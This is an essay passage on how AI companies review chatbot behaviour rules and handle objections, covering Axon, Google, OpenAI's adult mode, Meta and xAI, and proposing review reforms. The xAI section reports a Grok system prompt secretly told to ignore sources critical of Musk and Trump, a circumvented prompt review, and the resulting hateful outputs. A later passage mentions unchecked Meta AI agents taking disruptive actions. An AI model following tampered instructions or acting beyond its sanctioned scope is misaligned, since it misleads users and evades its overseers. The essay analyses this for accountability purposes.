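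In March 2026, OpenAI released tests based on its Model Spec, which partly fulfill another promise, to better measure how closely its models follow the Spec. The tests do not show whether a bad result or a tester's concerns can now stop a launch. To check that, outsiders would need the record of at least one update that users liked but OpenAI held back because its testers disliked it.

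## When reviewers object and are overruled

The testers who found the GPT-4o update slightly off told the decision-makers, but OpenAI released it anyway. The effect of a warning depends largely on how much power the objector has.

A reviewer can have the power to be consulted, to delay or to block. When the children's librarian protested against the example that gives a thirteen-year-old fasting guides, the director kept it. Each power would have let her do something different:

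| Power | What the librarian can do | What the director can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Give her opinion before the decision | Approve the example the same day |
| To delay | Hold the example back for thirty days | Approve it on day thirty-one |
| To block | Withhold her signature for good | Change the example or persuade her |

Stop authority lasts until someone resolves the objection, so whether it amounts to a delay or a veto depends on who may do that. The librarian has a veto if only she may declare her objection resolved, but if the director may do so the next morning, her objection causes only a one-night delay.

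A board or council that can recommend but not block is an advisory body. Meta's child safety staff appear to have had at most advisory power when they objected to some of the company's romance chatbots in early 2024. But formal powers don't reliably predict what happens. A company can break a promise to consult, and people with no formal power sometimes stop a project by resigning or talking to reporters.

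### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police. For about four years it had an AI Ethics Board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Resigning members wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before.

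Axon had also taken their advice, sometimes on important products. It kept facial recognition off its cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

In 2021, Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to mount Tasers on drones. The company proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. According to Policing Project (2023), the members took seriously the chance to save lives, but they worried about misuse, mechanical failures, and police using force more often, especially in Black and other marginalized communities. In May 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Since Axon could go ahead regardless, they also drew up safeguards. For example, police would need authorization from legislators before using the drones, and Axon would never release one that fired its weapon autonomously.

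Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones, linked to surveillance cameras, to station in schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" chief executive Rick Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

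Nine of the twelve members resigned. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one person who had supported it also resigned. That member must have objected to the new plan or to the way Axon announced it.

Axon overruled the board on whether to arm drones at all, then announced a plan to use them in schools without submitting it to the board for review. Even a veto over the pilot might not have stopped that announcement.

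The resignations led Axon to pause the project, which the vote had not done. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Smith said he had meant to "initiate a conversation" about a possible solution. But board members can resign only once, and those who did had no further say in what Axon built.

### What Axon did afterward

In September 2022, Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls the council independent, but according to The Markup, an Axon executive vice president leads it. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council evaluates a limited number of early-stage products each year, not the full product line. Axon has offered a report on the council's work in 2023, but when The Markup asked whether the council was advising on the armed drones, the company did not answer directly.

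Axon remained interested in the drones after the pause. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* reported that Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference in January 2023, the same week the former board members published their reasons for opposing Project ION. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and unmanned ground vehicles.

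A foundation that promotes alternatives to violence submitted a shareholder proposal to end Axon's Taser drone project. Axon replied that it estimated police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analyzed. It did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked. In September 2023, the company said it was still exploring the concept and had no such product for sale.

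The board's earlier success with facial recognition didn't last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could match faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. About 50 officers took part, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Staff analyzed the results later at the station, so the officers did not learn of any matches while on patrol.

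Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon had paused this work in 2019 because the technology was not ready for responsible use. He told the Associated Press that it had since become much more accurate. Greater accuracy would be a sound reason to revisit the old advice. Friedman asked Axon to publish its evaluations so that others could judge the improvement, but the board that had found the technology too unreliable was no longer there to examine them.

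### Google's council of 2019

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, introduced its eight members on March 26, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April, for the council to consider difficult questions such as facial recognition, but the announcement gave it no power to delay or block anything.

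Time reported that within a week, one invitee declined to join the council and Google staff petitioned the company to remove another, Kay Coles James, largely over her positions on transgender rights. James was president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. On April 4, Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was ending it.

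This case is poor evidence that companies ignore advice, because the council apparently never gave any. It does show that an advisory body has little protection when its members serve at a company's invitation. The employees who signed the petition influenced the outcome more than the council's members did, even though they had no role in the review.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults more closely resembles Meta's chatbot standards because it would have changed what a model may say. It also put a group of advisers in direct conflict with the company.

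| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | OpenAI introduces a council on wellbeing. Hours later, chief executive Sam Altman announces erotica for adults, starting in December. |
| December 2025 | The planned launch date passes, and OpenAI aims for the first quarter of 2026. |
| January 2026 | The council unanimously opposes the plan. |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch but still intends to go ahead. |
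| Late March 2026 | OpenAI shelves the plan indefinitely. |

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a council made up mostly of researchers in psychology, mental health and child development. Its members would advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but the company would still make the decisions: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Some members had already helped with parental controls, and OpenAI credited them with shaping the tone of its messages to parents whose child may be in distress.

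The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes the January meeting. The advisors argued that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the protections. One of them, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach." OpenAI had already made its decision and told them that it would go ahead despite their concerns.

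Data supported the warning about minors. OpenAI's age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have treated 12 million of them as adults. Even at a 1% error rate, it would have misclassified a million. Many of these minors would never have asked for erotica, but the age check would not have stopped those who did.

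Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, citing the Financial Times, put the error rate above 10% and reported OpenAI's reply that this was within the industry's standard range. A rate within that range could still be too high for this use. OpenAI could have let fewer minors through by treating more users whose age was uncertain as children, but that would have locked out more adults.

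Employees also warned of compulsive use, requests for increasingly extreme content, and chatbots displacing real relationships. Engineers found that when they trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Engadget reported that one senior employee left the company over the issue.

OpenAI also dismissed its vice president of product policy, who had told colleagues that she opposed the plan. According to Futurism, the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Colleagues who knew only that she had objected and then lost her job might still have become more reluctant to object.

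### Whether the council's advice worked

By the end of March, the council had the outcome it wanted, about two months after OpenAI had refused it. One explanation is that the council's advice took time to persuade OpenAI. When OpenAI shelved the plan, it said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence," which was close to the council's first objection. The members' warning also became public after OpenAI postponed the product in early March and before it shelved the plan later that month, and the phrase about a suicide coach probably made the product harder to defend.

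The other explanation is commercial. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside," and suggests that this objection may have been decisive. In the same week, OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, as it retreated more widely from what it called "side quests." When OpenAI postponed the adult mode earlier in March, a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* attributed the delay to work that mattered more to more users.

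The commercial explanation seems stronger. OpenAI knew the council's view in January and did not change course. By late March, it also faced doubts from investors, persistent technical problems and bad publicity, and it had a new strategy of concentrating on fewer products. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a news agency report, mentions both the risks to society and reputation and the move to drop peripheral projects. The council's advice could still have contributed by giving employees and investors a vivid account of what might go wrong. It isn't publicly known when investors first raised their doubts or whether any of them cited the council.

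A profitable product would be a better test of the council's influence. If the adult mode had promised large revenues and OpenAI had dropped it anyway, the council's objections would be a more likely cause of that decision.

OpenAI could still revive the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions internal discussions about scrapping it, but Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that it had no launch date but had not been canceled. There was no public sign of a revival by early December 2026. If the plan does return, the council will be in the same position as in January, unless the company has since given it more power.

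### A change that skipped the usual review

A company can also avoid objections by not consulting reviewers. On January 7, 2025, Meta replaced its hate speech policy for users' posts with one on "hateful conduct" and dropped several restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. In the new text, Meta explicitly allowed users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill and cited political and religious debate as the reason.

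Changes to these rules had normally gone through Meta's policy forum. The New York Times reported that Mark Zuckerberg instead prepared this change with a small group in about six weeks, and that it surprised employees on the company's policy and integrity teams.

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts, funded by Meta, that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. In April 2025, the Board wrote that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure," without telling the public what work, if any, the company had done beforehand to assess the effects on human rights. It called on Meta to assess those effects. In the same set of decisions, the Board upheld Meta's choice to leave up two videos about transgender people, so it objected to the procedure even though it did not want every such post removed. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings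 on individual posts but may decline its policy recommendations.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, defended the change in a company post. He argued that the rules were too restrictive and that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they could say on television or in Congress. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Zuckerberg added that the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point" toward free speech.

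These reasons support changing the rules, but they don't justify skipping the review. The people who had spent years on the old rules were the most likely to know which groups had needed them, and why. A defender of the procedure could argue that the forum had produced the rules Zuckerberg considered a failure, so he had little reason to ask its permission to undo them. A wide consultation might also have leaked.

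The policy department was not clearly "bypassed," because Kaplan led it and announced the change himself. A sign-off sheet could truthfully have shown the department's approval even if most of its specialists learned of the change when the public did.

### Why companies keep reviewers they can ignore

An advisory body costs money and can embarrass the company that created it, as Axon discovered. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for why organizations keep such structures anyway. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organizations adopt offices and procedures partly because society expects a proper organization to have them. These structures bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. When an expected procedure would get in the way, the organization separates it from daily work, which Meyer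 and Rowan called decoupling. Managers then avoid inspecting the results too closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs.

The city council might fund only libraries that have an ethics review. The library's director could truthfully meet that condition by appointing an ethicist to review the rulebook each spring, even if the drafters kept writing examples as they did before.

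Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied a similar problem in employment. US civil rights law banned discrimination but didn't specify what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she showed that employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and antidiscrimination rules. These showed attention to the law while leaving managers much of their discretion. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges had come to accept such structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. If courts treated AI companies the same way, signatures from four departments could help a company defend itself in a lawsuit even if nobody had read all the rules.

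A structure that begins as a symbol can also become useful. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared 708 American workplaces in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). The share of women and Black employees in management rose more where employers had made a staff member or committee responsible for diversity than where they had relied on training. Axon's first board also secured real changes before 2022. Whether a review body is symbolic therefore depends on how the company uses it, which can change from one decision to the next.

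*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, shows decoupling from the inside through interviews with people who handled ethical questions at technology companies. These employees had to work within beliefs they might otherwise have challenged, including that technical fixes can solve most problems and that the market determines how much ethics a company can afford. An ethicist who accepts the second belief will raise objections that are cheap to satisfy and may never raise the expensive ones, in which case no one has to overrule her.

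Sanna Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), also found that companies' ethics policies were disconnected from their practices. Ethics workers struggled to get attention in organizations built around product launches, and could seldom express their concerns in the metrics companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. They had little formal support, so raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for those from marginalized backgrounds.

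Both studies rely mainly on accounts from people who do ethics work. A product manager might describe some of the same episodes as sensible decisions in which the ethicist was heard but was wrong. Neither study can show how often that description would be accurate.

### Who should have the last word

Altman defended the adult mode by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) and comparing the plan to how society treats R-rated films. The wellbeing council was also unelected, and its members would not have answered to users, courts or shareholders if their advice had been bad, whereas OpenAI's leaders would. That is a good reason to leave the decision with the leaders, who can lose their jobs over it. Doing so also reduces the problem of many hands, since a chief executive who overrules a written objection can't claim that nobody knew.

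The strength of the case depends on whether anyone can hold the leader to account. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Children who use a chatbot have no vote in the company that makes it, and may not know that a rule has harmed them.

Members of Axon's former board also made the argument about elected leaders, but they used it to support a safeguard that would have required legislators, not Axon, to authorize police use of the drones. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop." On this view, being unelected weakens the executive's claim to decide as much as the advisers'.

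Giving every department a veto would prevent objections from being overruled, but it would also block good rules. Suppose a company considers 1,000 proposed rules, of which 100 are harmful. Each reviewer misses 30% of the harmful rules and wrongly objects to 5% of the harmless ones, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| | One reviewer has a veto | Four reviewers each have a veto |
|---|---|---|
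| Harmful rules that take effect | 30 | about 1 |
| Harmless rules blocked | 45 | about 167 |

The three additional vetoes stop about 29 more harmful rules but also block about 122 more harmless ones. They are worth having if letting a harmful rule through is more than about four times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That seems clearly true for a rule on romance with children, but doubtful for one on exclamation marks. If 30% of the reviewers' misses come from a shared source, about nine harmful rules still get through, and the vetoes are worth having only if letting one through is more than about six times as bad.

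Blocking a change also leaves the old rule in force, and the old rule may be harmful. The fasting guides are already in the library's rulebook, so removing them would be a change. If every function had a veto, the policy specialist, who believes a library should not question what its readers borrow, could keep the guides there over everyone else's objections.

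## Changing the review inside the company

A company might drop its internal review if the review misses harms, blocks good rules and lets a director dismiss objections. It could instead let the people who build its chatbot write the rules, and correct the rules when users complain. Something close to this happened three times in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when instructions reached its chatbot Grok without an effective check.

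### How instructions got around xAI's review

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the instruction after people pointed it out. Babuschkin considered this a sign that the system worked, since xAI let users read its prompts.

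Early on May 14, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented," xAI wrote in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that the company did not say who made the change. Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

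The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company also planned a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 to the code that fed Grok restored a set of old instructions for 16 hours. These included instructions not to fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, Grok matched the tone of threads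 full of hate speech.

According to xAI, it had a review in May, but somebody could bypass it. More careful approvers would not have helped. The July instructions came in through a code change, so a reviewer who watched only for prompt edits may have had nothing to look at. In its explanation, xAI did not say whether anyone reviewed the update. In a July letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked xAI which of the checks it promised in May it had put in place.

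A company can prevent this by having its software reject any prompt or training file that lacks current sign-offs. Reviewers also need to approve the full text the model will receive, including anything the code adds. These checks slow changes down, and a company sometimes has to change a prompt within hours, so it also needs an emergency process with a review the next day.

These are xAI's own explanations, and blaming a rogue employee or a forgotten piece of code is convenient for the company. They don't show that a review would have caught the July instructions, which look fairly harmless. But without a review, users are the first people to check an instruction, and in July they found the problem when they read responses praising Hitler.

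### Getting approvers to see the harm

If approvers overlook harmful examples in a long rulebook, a company can require them to sign off on each high-risk example separately. The drafters mark every high-risk example, such as one that involves a child or self-harm, and each approver records whether they approve it and explains why in one sentence. At five minutes per example, 60 marked examples would take four approvers 20 hours in total.

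No one appears to have tested this on behavior rules. The case for it is mostly arithmetic, since an approver who reads a random tenth of a rulebook will probably miss every harmful example if there are only a few. An approver can still sign without thinking, much as nurses complete required double checks but seldom do them independently. The drafters may also fail to mark the right examples. The library's drafters might not have marked the lonely boy's example, because they thought of it as a matter of friendly tone. They would have marked it if told to mark every answer that a child might receive.

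A second change is to have approvers read alone before any discussion. Each would write a verdict with reasons before seeing colleagues' comments or signatures, or the product team's summary. The evidence for this change is stronger but still indirect, because it comes from the experiments on hidden profiles and on pairs of inspectors. Hiding earlier signatures would also prevent cascades.

Approvers who read the rules separately raise more objections to harmless ones, and somebody has to sort these objections out. The approvers still have to talk afterward, or the others won't learn what the engineer knows about lonely readers.

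The third change is to attach machine-generated test cases to the draft. An AI model writes perhaps 50 messages that a proposed rule might apply to, varying the user's age, mood and purpose. The company instructs an existing model to follow the rule when answering these messages, and approvers read the answers. They would then see the chatbot tell a range of children that it misses them, instead of judging one sentence in one example.

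xAI did something similar after the July failure. It ran what engineers call ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the bad answers. The same experiments before release might have exposed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to include threads full of extremist posts.

The machine tests of OpenAI's Model Spec looked for inconsistency, so their success suggests only by analogy that similar tests would find harm. A model that receives a rule as an instruction may also behave differently from one trained on it. Generating the cases takes little effort, but reading them takes time, and approvers with 50 answers per rule will start to skim the answers too.

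### Getting approvers to judge by another standard

Approvers who notice an answer and consider it fine need a different question. A company could appoint a reviewer who asks only how the answer will affect the person who receives it, and who has no duty to consider liability, politics or consistency. At the library, this could be the children's librarian. She would not have to be cleverer than the lawyer, because she would be the only reviewer whose job was to consider the boy. The company would have to pay the reviewer's salary and accept some friction with a product team that likes warm answers.

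Expiry dates are meant to keep exceptions from becoming precedents. The exception that let the chatbot say "I'm sorry" about a dead dog would lapse after six months unless the drafters justified it again. Once it lapsed, they could not cite it to justify another exception.

NASA's O-ring waivers suggest a limit to this remedy, because each one covered a single flight and NASA kept renewing them. Each renewal therefore needs new evidence, such as a sample of real conversations, and not just a lack of complaints. Gathering that evidence takes time, so a company with hundreds of exceptions would soon fall behind or renew them in bulk.

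Approvers can also compare a proposal with both the original standard and the last version. The form would show all three texts side by side, and the drafters would have to explain every difference between the proposal and the original standard. In the lonely boy's case, approvers would have seen "the chatbot does not claim to have feelings" next to "I'll miss you terribly."

The original may have been wrong, as OpenAI's curt 2022 refusal about self-harm arguably was, so the comparison should require an explanation of any differences but should not automatically favor the oldest text. The case for expiry dates and for this comparison rests on an analogy with Vaughan's account of NASA, and no one seems to have tested either on people who approve rules.

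### Imagined failures and assigned critics

Psychologists have tested two related techniques for making people more critical of a plan. In a premortem, which Gary Klein described in 2007, a leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Members write down every reason they can think of and take turns reading them out, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan.

Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the research on premortems thin. Klein's article cites one study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Klein wrote that imagining the event had already happened improved people's ability to identify reasons "correctly," but the study did not assess the quality of the reasons.

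Later studies, two of which Collins describes, measured confidence, the quality of ideas, or action:

| Study | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veinott and colleagues, 2010 | 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown in one of five ways | Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much after a premortem as after listing pros and cons, or only cons |
| Gallop and colleagues, 2016 | 101 program managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, looked for risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo | Premortem teams found more risks that experts rated creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did |
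| Keysor and colleagues, 2020 | 53 students assessed a university's plan after a security breach | Confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task |
| Gandhi, 2021 | 2,345 people predicted sports results or their own success at a goal or puzzle | A premortem lowered confidence but made no difference to whether people acted to improve their results |

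The torpedo study is the most relevant. Its participants did similar work for a living, and the experts rated the risks blind. The experts also knew which hard-to-predict problems had occurred in the historical case behind the scenario, and the premortem teams had identified more of those problems. Lower confidence is a weaker result, because a reviewer can lose confidence in every rule without getting better at identifying the harmful ones.

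In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no significant difference between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in groups, but the sample was too small to rule one out. If working alone is about as good, approvers could do a premortem during their independent reading.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) also reports that participants who imagined failing blamed the failure more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. The library's drafters might likewise write that a child had lied about her age or that her parents had not supervised her. The instruction should therefore be to identify what in the text of the rule allowed the harm.

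The other technique is to assign a devil's advocate to argue against the group. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared small groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which a member only played that role. In the role-playing groups, the others either knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's own view. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

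An assigned critic is probably still better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that received only an expert's recommendation. But the 2001 results are a reason not to rotate the role of recipient's reviewer among the four departments, since a company can't order anyone to be sincere. The children's librarian would hold the view sincerely, but her colleagues might discount her after many objections.

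### Making an objection count

Barkett and colleagues recommend that when an approver objects, the company record the objection, answer it in writing and pass it upward by a route that the product managers don't control. To dismiss the librarian's protest about the fasting guides, the director would have to write down why a thirteen-year-old should receive them, and he might not be able to.

Barkett and colleagues base this on an analogy with three disasters in which people objected through the proper channels and were overruled. The US State Department has used a similar procedure, the Dissent Channel, since 1971. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the policy did not change. A written reply guarantees that someone has answered the objection, though they may not have considered it carefully. The reply is also a document that a plaintiff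 could later use in court, so the legal department may press reviewers to object by telephone.

The second change is to name on the form one executive who is responsible for the decision. Nobody can then attribute it afterward to a committee, or to "we," as OpenAI did in its account of the GPT-4o update.

But accountability doesn't always make people think harder. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their judgments. They concluded that people were most likely to think self-critically if they learned in advance that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to say it. An executive who answers to a chief executive known to want racier chatbots would have little reason to reconsider.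 She would do better if she also had to explain to people outside the product group how she had reached her decision.

Finally, a company can give someone outside the product chain of command the authority to stop a rule. Barkett and colleagues note that NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. They recommend safety staff who can halt a release and can't be overruled by managers under that kind of pressure. This recommendation is again inferred from disasters, and nobody has compared AI companies that have such staff with those that don't.

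The person with this authority will sometimes be wrong, and has little to lose from a delay. The company can limit the damage by restricting the authority to marked examples and requiring written reasons. It can't fully solve the opposite problem: the person may hesitate to use the authority because the chief executive usually hires them and can replace them.

### A birthday present

The lonely boy's example would be too easy a test of these changes, since several of them came from it. Suppose instead that the library's drafters propose an example in which a mother writes from a family account. She says her son turns fifteen on Saturday and asks what he has been reading so that she can buy him a book. The answer marked acceptable lists his last six requests and recommends a novel. The answer marked unacceptable, which testers found unhelpful, suggests that she ask him.

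The harm depends on what the boy has requested. If he has asked for novels about coming out as gay or about violent fathers, the chatbot has just revealed those requests to his parents.

| Step | How it could catch the harm | How the example could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | The example mentions a fifteen-year-old, so the drafters mark it. | They mark answers that a child might receive, and this one goes to an adult. |
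| Reading alone | The ethicist remembers being fifteen. | The lawyer finds that state law lets parents see a child's library records, and the others think about presents. |
| Test cases | In one case, the boy has requested novels about coming out. | The cases vary the mother's wording but not the boy's reading. |
| Recipient's reviewer | The librarian thinks of everyone the answer affects. | She thinks of the recipient, who is delighted. |
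| Premortem | Someone writes that the chatbot revealed a secret. | Someone writes that a stranger posed as the mother, and the drafters add a password. |
| Original standard | The first rulebook barred the chatbot from telling anyone what another reader had requested. | The last version already allows it for children under eight, and everyone agrees that the first rulebook was too strict. |
| Objection | The person with stop authority holds the example until the chatbot asks for the boy's consent. | That person believes parents are entitled to know. |

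The test cases seem most likely to work, because they would show approvers an actual list with a secret in it. The recipient's reviewer misses the harm if she follows her instructions exactly, because her question covers only the person who receives the answer, and here the harm falls on someone else. The library should extend her question to anyone the answer is about.

The last row shows a disagreement about values. Some parents would say that the rule is right and that the library shouldn't keep secrets from them. A redesigned review can't settle this, but it would record who decided and why. If the example passes review, a trainer might extend it to husbands who ask what their wives have been reading, and only a check on the training material would catch that.

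### Meta's automated risk review

All these changes take people's time, and Meta has moved in the other direction. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents showing that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a new feature or update before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team fills out a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met them. Human review would no longer be the default, and the team would decide whether to ask for it.

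These reviews cover products and features, and there is no public sign that Meta's chatbot standards went through them. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues," and that it audited the automated decisions. CPO Magazine reported that Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, denied that the tool makes decisions about risk. That could be true if people write the requirements and the software only matches projects to them. The quality of the review would then depend on those requirements and on how honestly and perceptively the product team fills out the form.

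In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained the cuts to staff by saying that technology could now handle routine processes, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported more than 100 layoffs.

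Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, called the results clear. In most cases AI does a first pass, and experts check its work for accuracy and spend more of their time on novel cases. The system fills in documents that used to take experts hours, and it can flag a problem while engineers are still writing the code. But Protti gave no error rates for the old process or the new one, so outsiders can't check the claim that the reviews have improved.

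According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If it automated 90% of those decisions and wrongly cleared 1% of them, about 16 risky projects would get through each month. A random audit of 5% of the automated decisions would have about a 56% chance of including at least one of those projects. The 1% and 5% are hypothetical, because Meta has not published either figure.

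People who know the process disagree about it. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI and have humans check it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and their employer doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks."

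Krieger's objection is the more serious one for behavior rules. A drafter who saw nothing wrong with the lonely boy's example would answer "no" to a question about emotional harm, and the software would have no basis for flagging that answer. If the drafter also decides whether the example is novel enough to need human review, the same oversight defeats both checks. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, adds that AI can't make up for flawed policies. Meta says that senior experts decide on new AI products that its existing requirements don't cover, and that it then turns their decisions into requirements. This makes later decisions consistent, but if the experts get the first one wrong, the system will repeat the mistake quickly and at scale.

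Meta has had mixed results with a separate AI system that enforces its rules on users' posts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarized employees' complaints that the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta answered that in its latest tests, AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both could be true, since accuracy can improve on average while getting worse in some languages. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that major technical and security incidents at the company rose 40% in a year as AI agents took on more work. It also reports that an internal post described "large-scale, disruptive actions" by unchecked agents. Neither report is about risk review, but both suggest that Meta should measure its automated reviews closely.

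Automation could help more as an additional reader. An AI model can read all 500 examples in a rulebook, which no approver will do, and flag any that might hurt somebody. People would then read the flagged examples and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which ones were flagged, so that they wouldn't read less carefully because the software had already checked them.

To find out how well this works, a company could plant examples it knows to be harmful in a draft and count how many the software and the approvers each catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The planted examples would also give approvers individual feedback. When people in Cymek's experiments expected such feedback, sharing the work no longer made them less careful. Someone would have to remove every planted example before the rulebook reached the training staff.

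## Checks from outside the company

A company can plant only examples it already knows are harmful. If everyone at the library believes that a warm chatbot is good for lonely children, nobody will plant the answer in which the chatbot tells a boy it will miss him. The approvers will score well, and that answer will stay in the rulebook. An outsider might not share the belief.

### What an outsider adds

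The formula for common-cause failure shows how much this could help. When four colleagues each missed 30% of harmful rules and shared 30% of those misses, 9.2% of harmful rules got past all of them. The benefit of a fifth reviewer depends on who it is:

| Fifth reviewer | All five miss |
|---|---|
| A colleague like the other four | 9.0% |
| An outsider who misses 30%, independently | 2.8% |
| An outsider who misses 60%, independently | 5.5% |
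| An outsider who misses 30%, but whom the shared source also misleads half the time | 5.9% |

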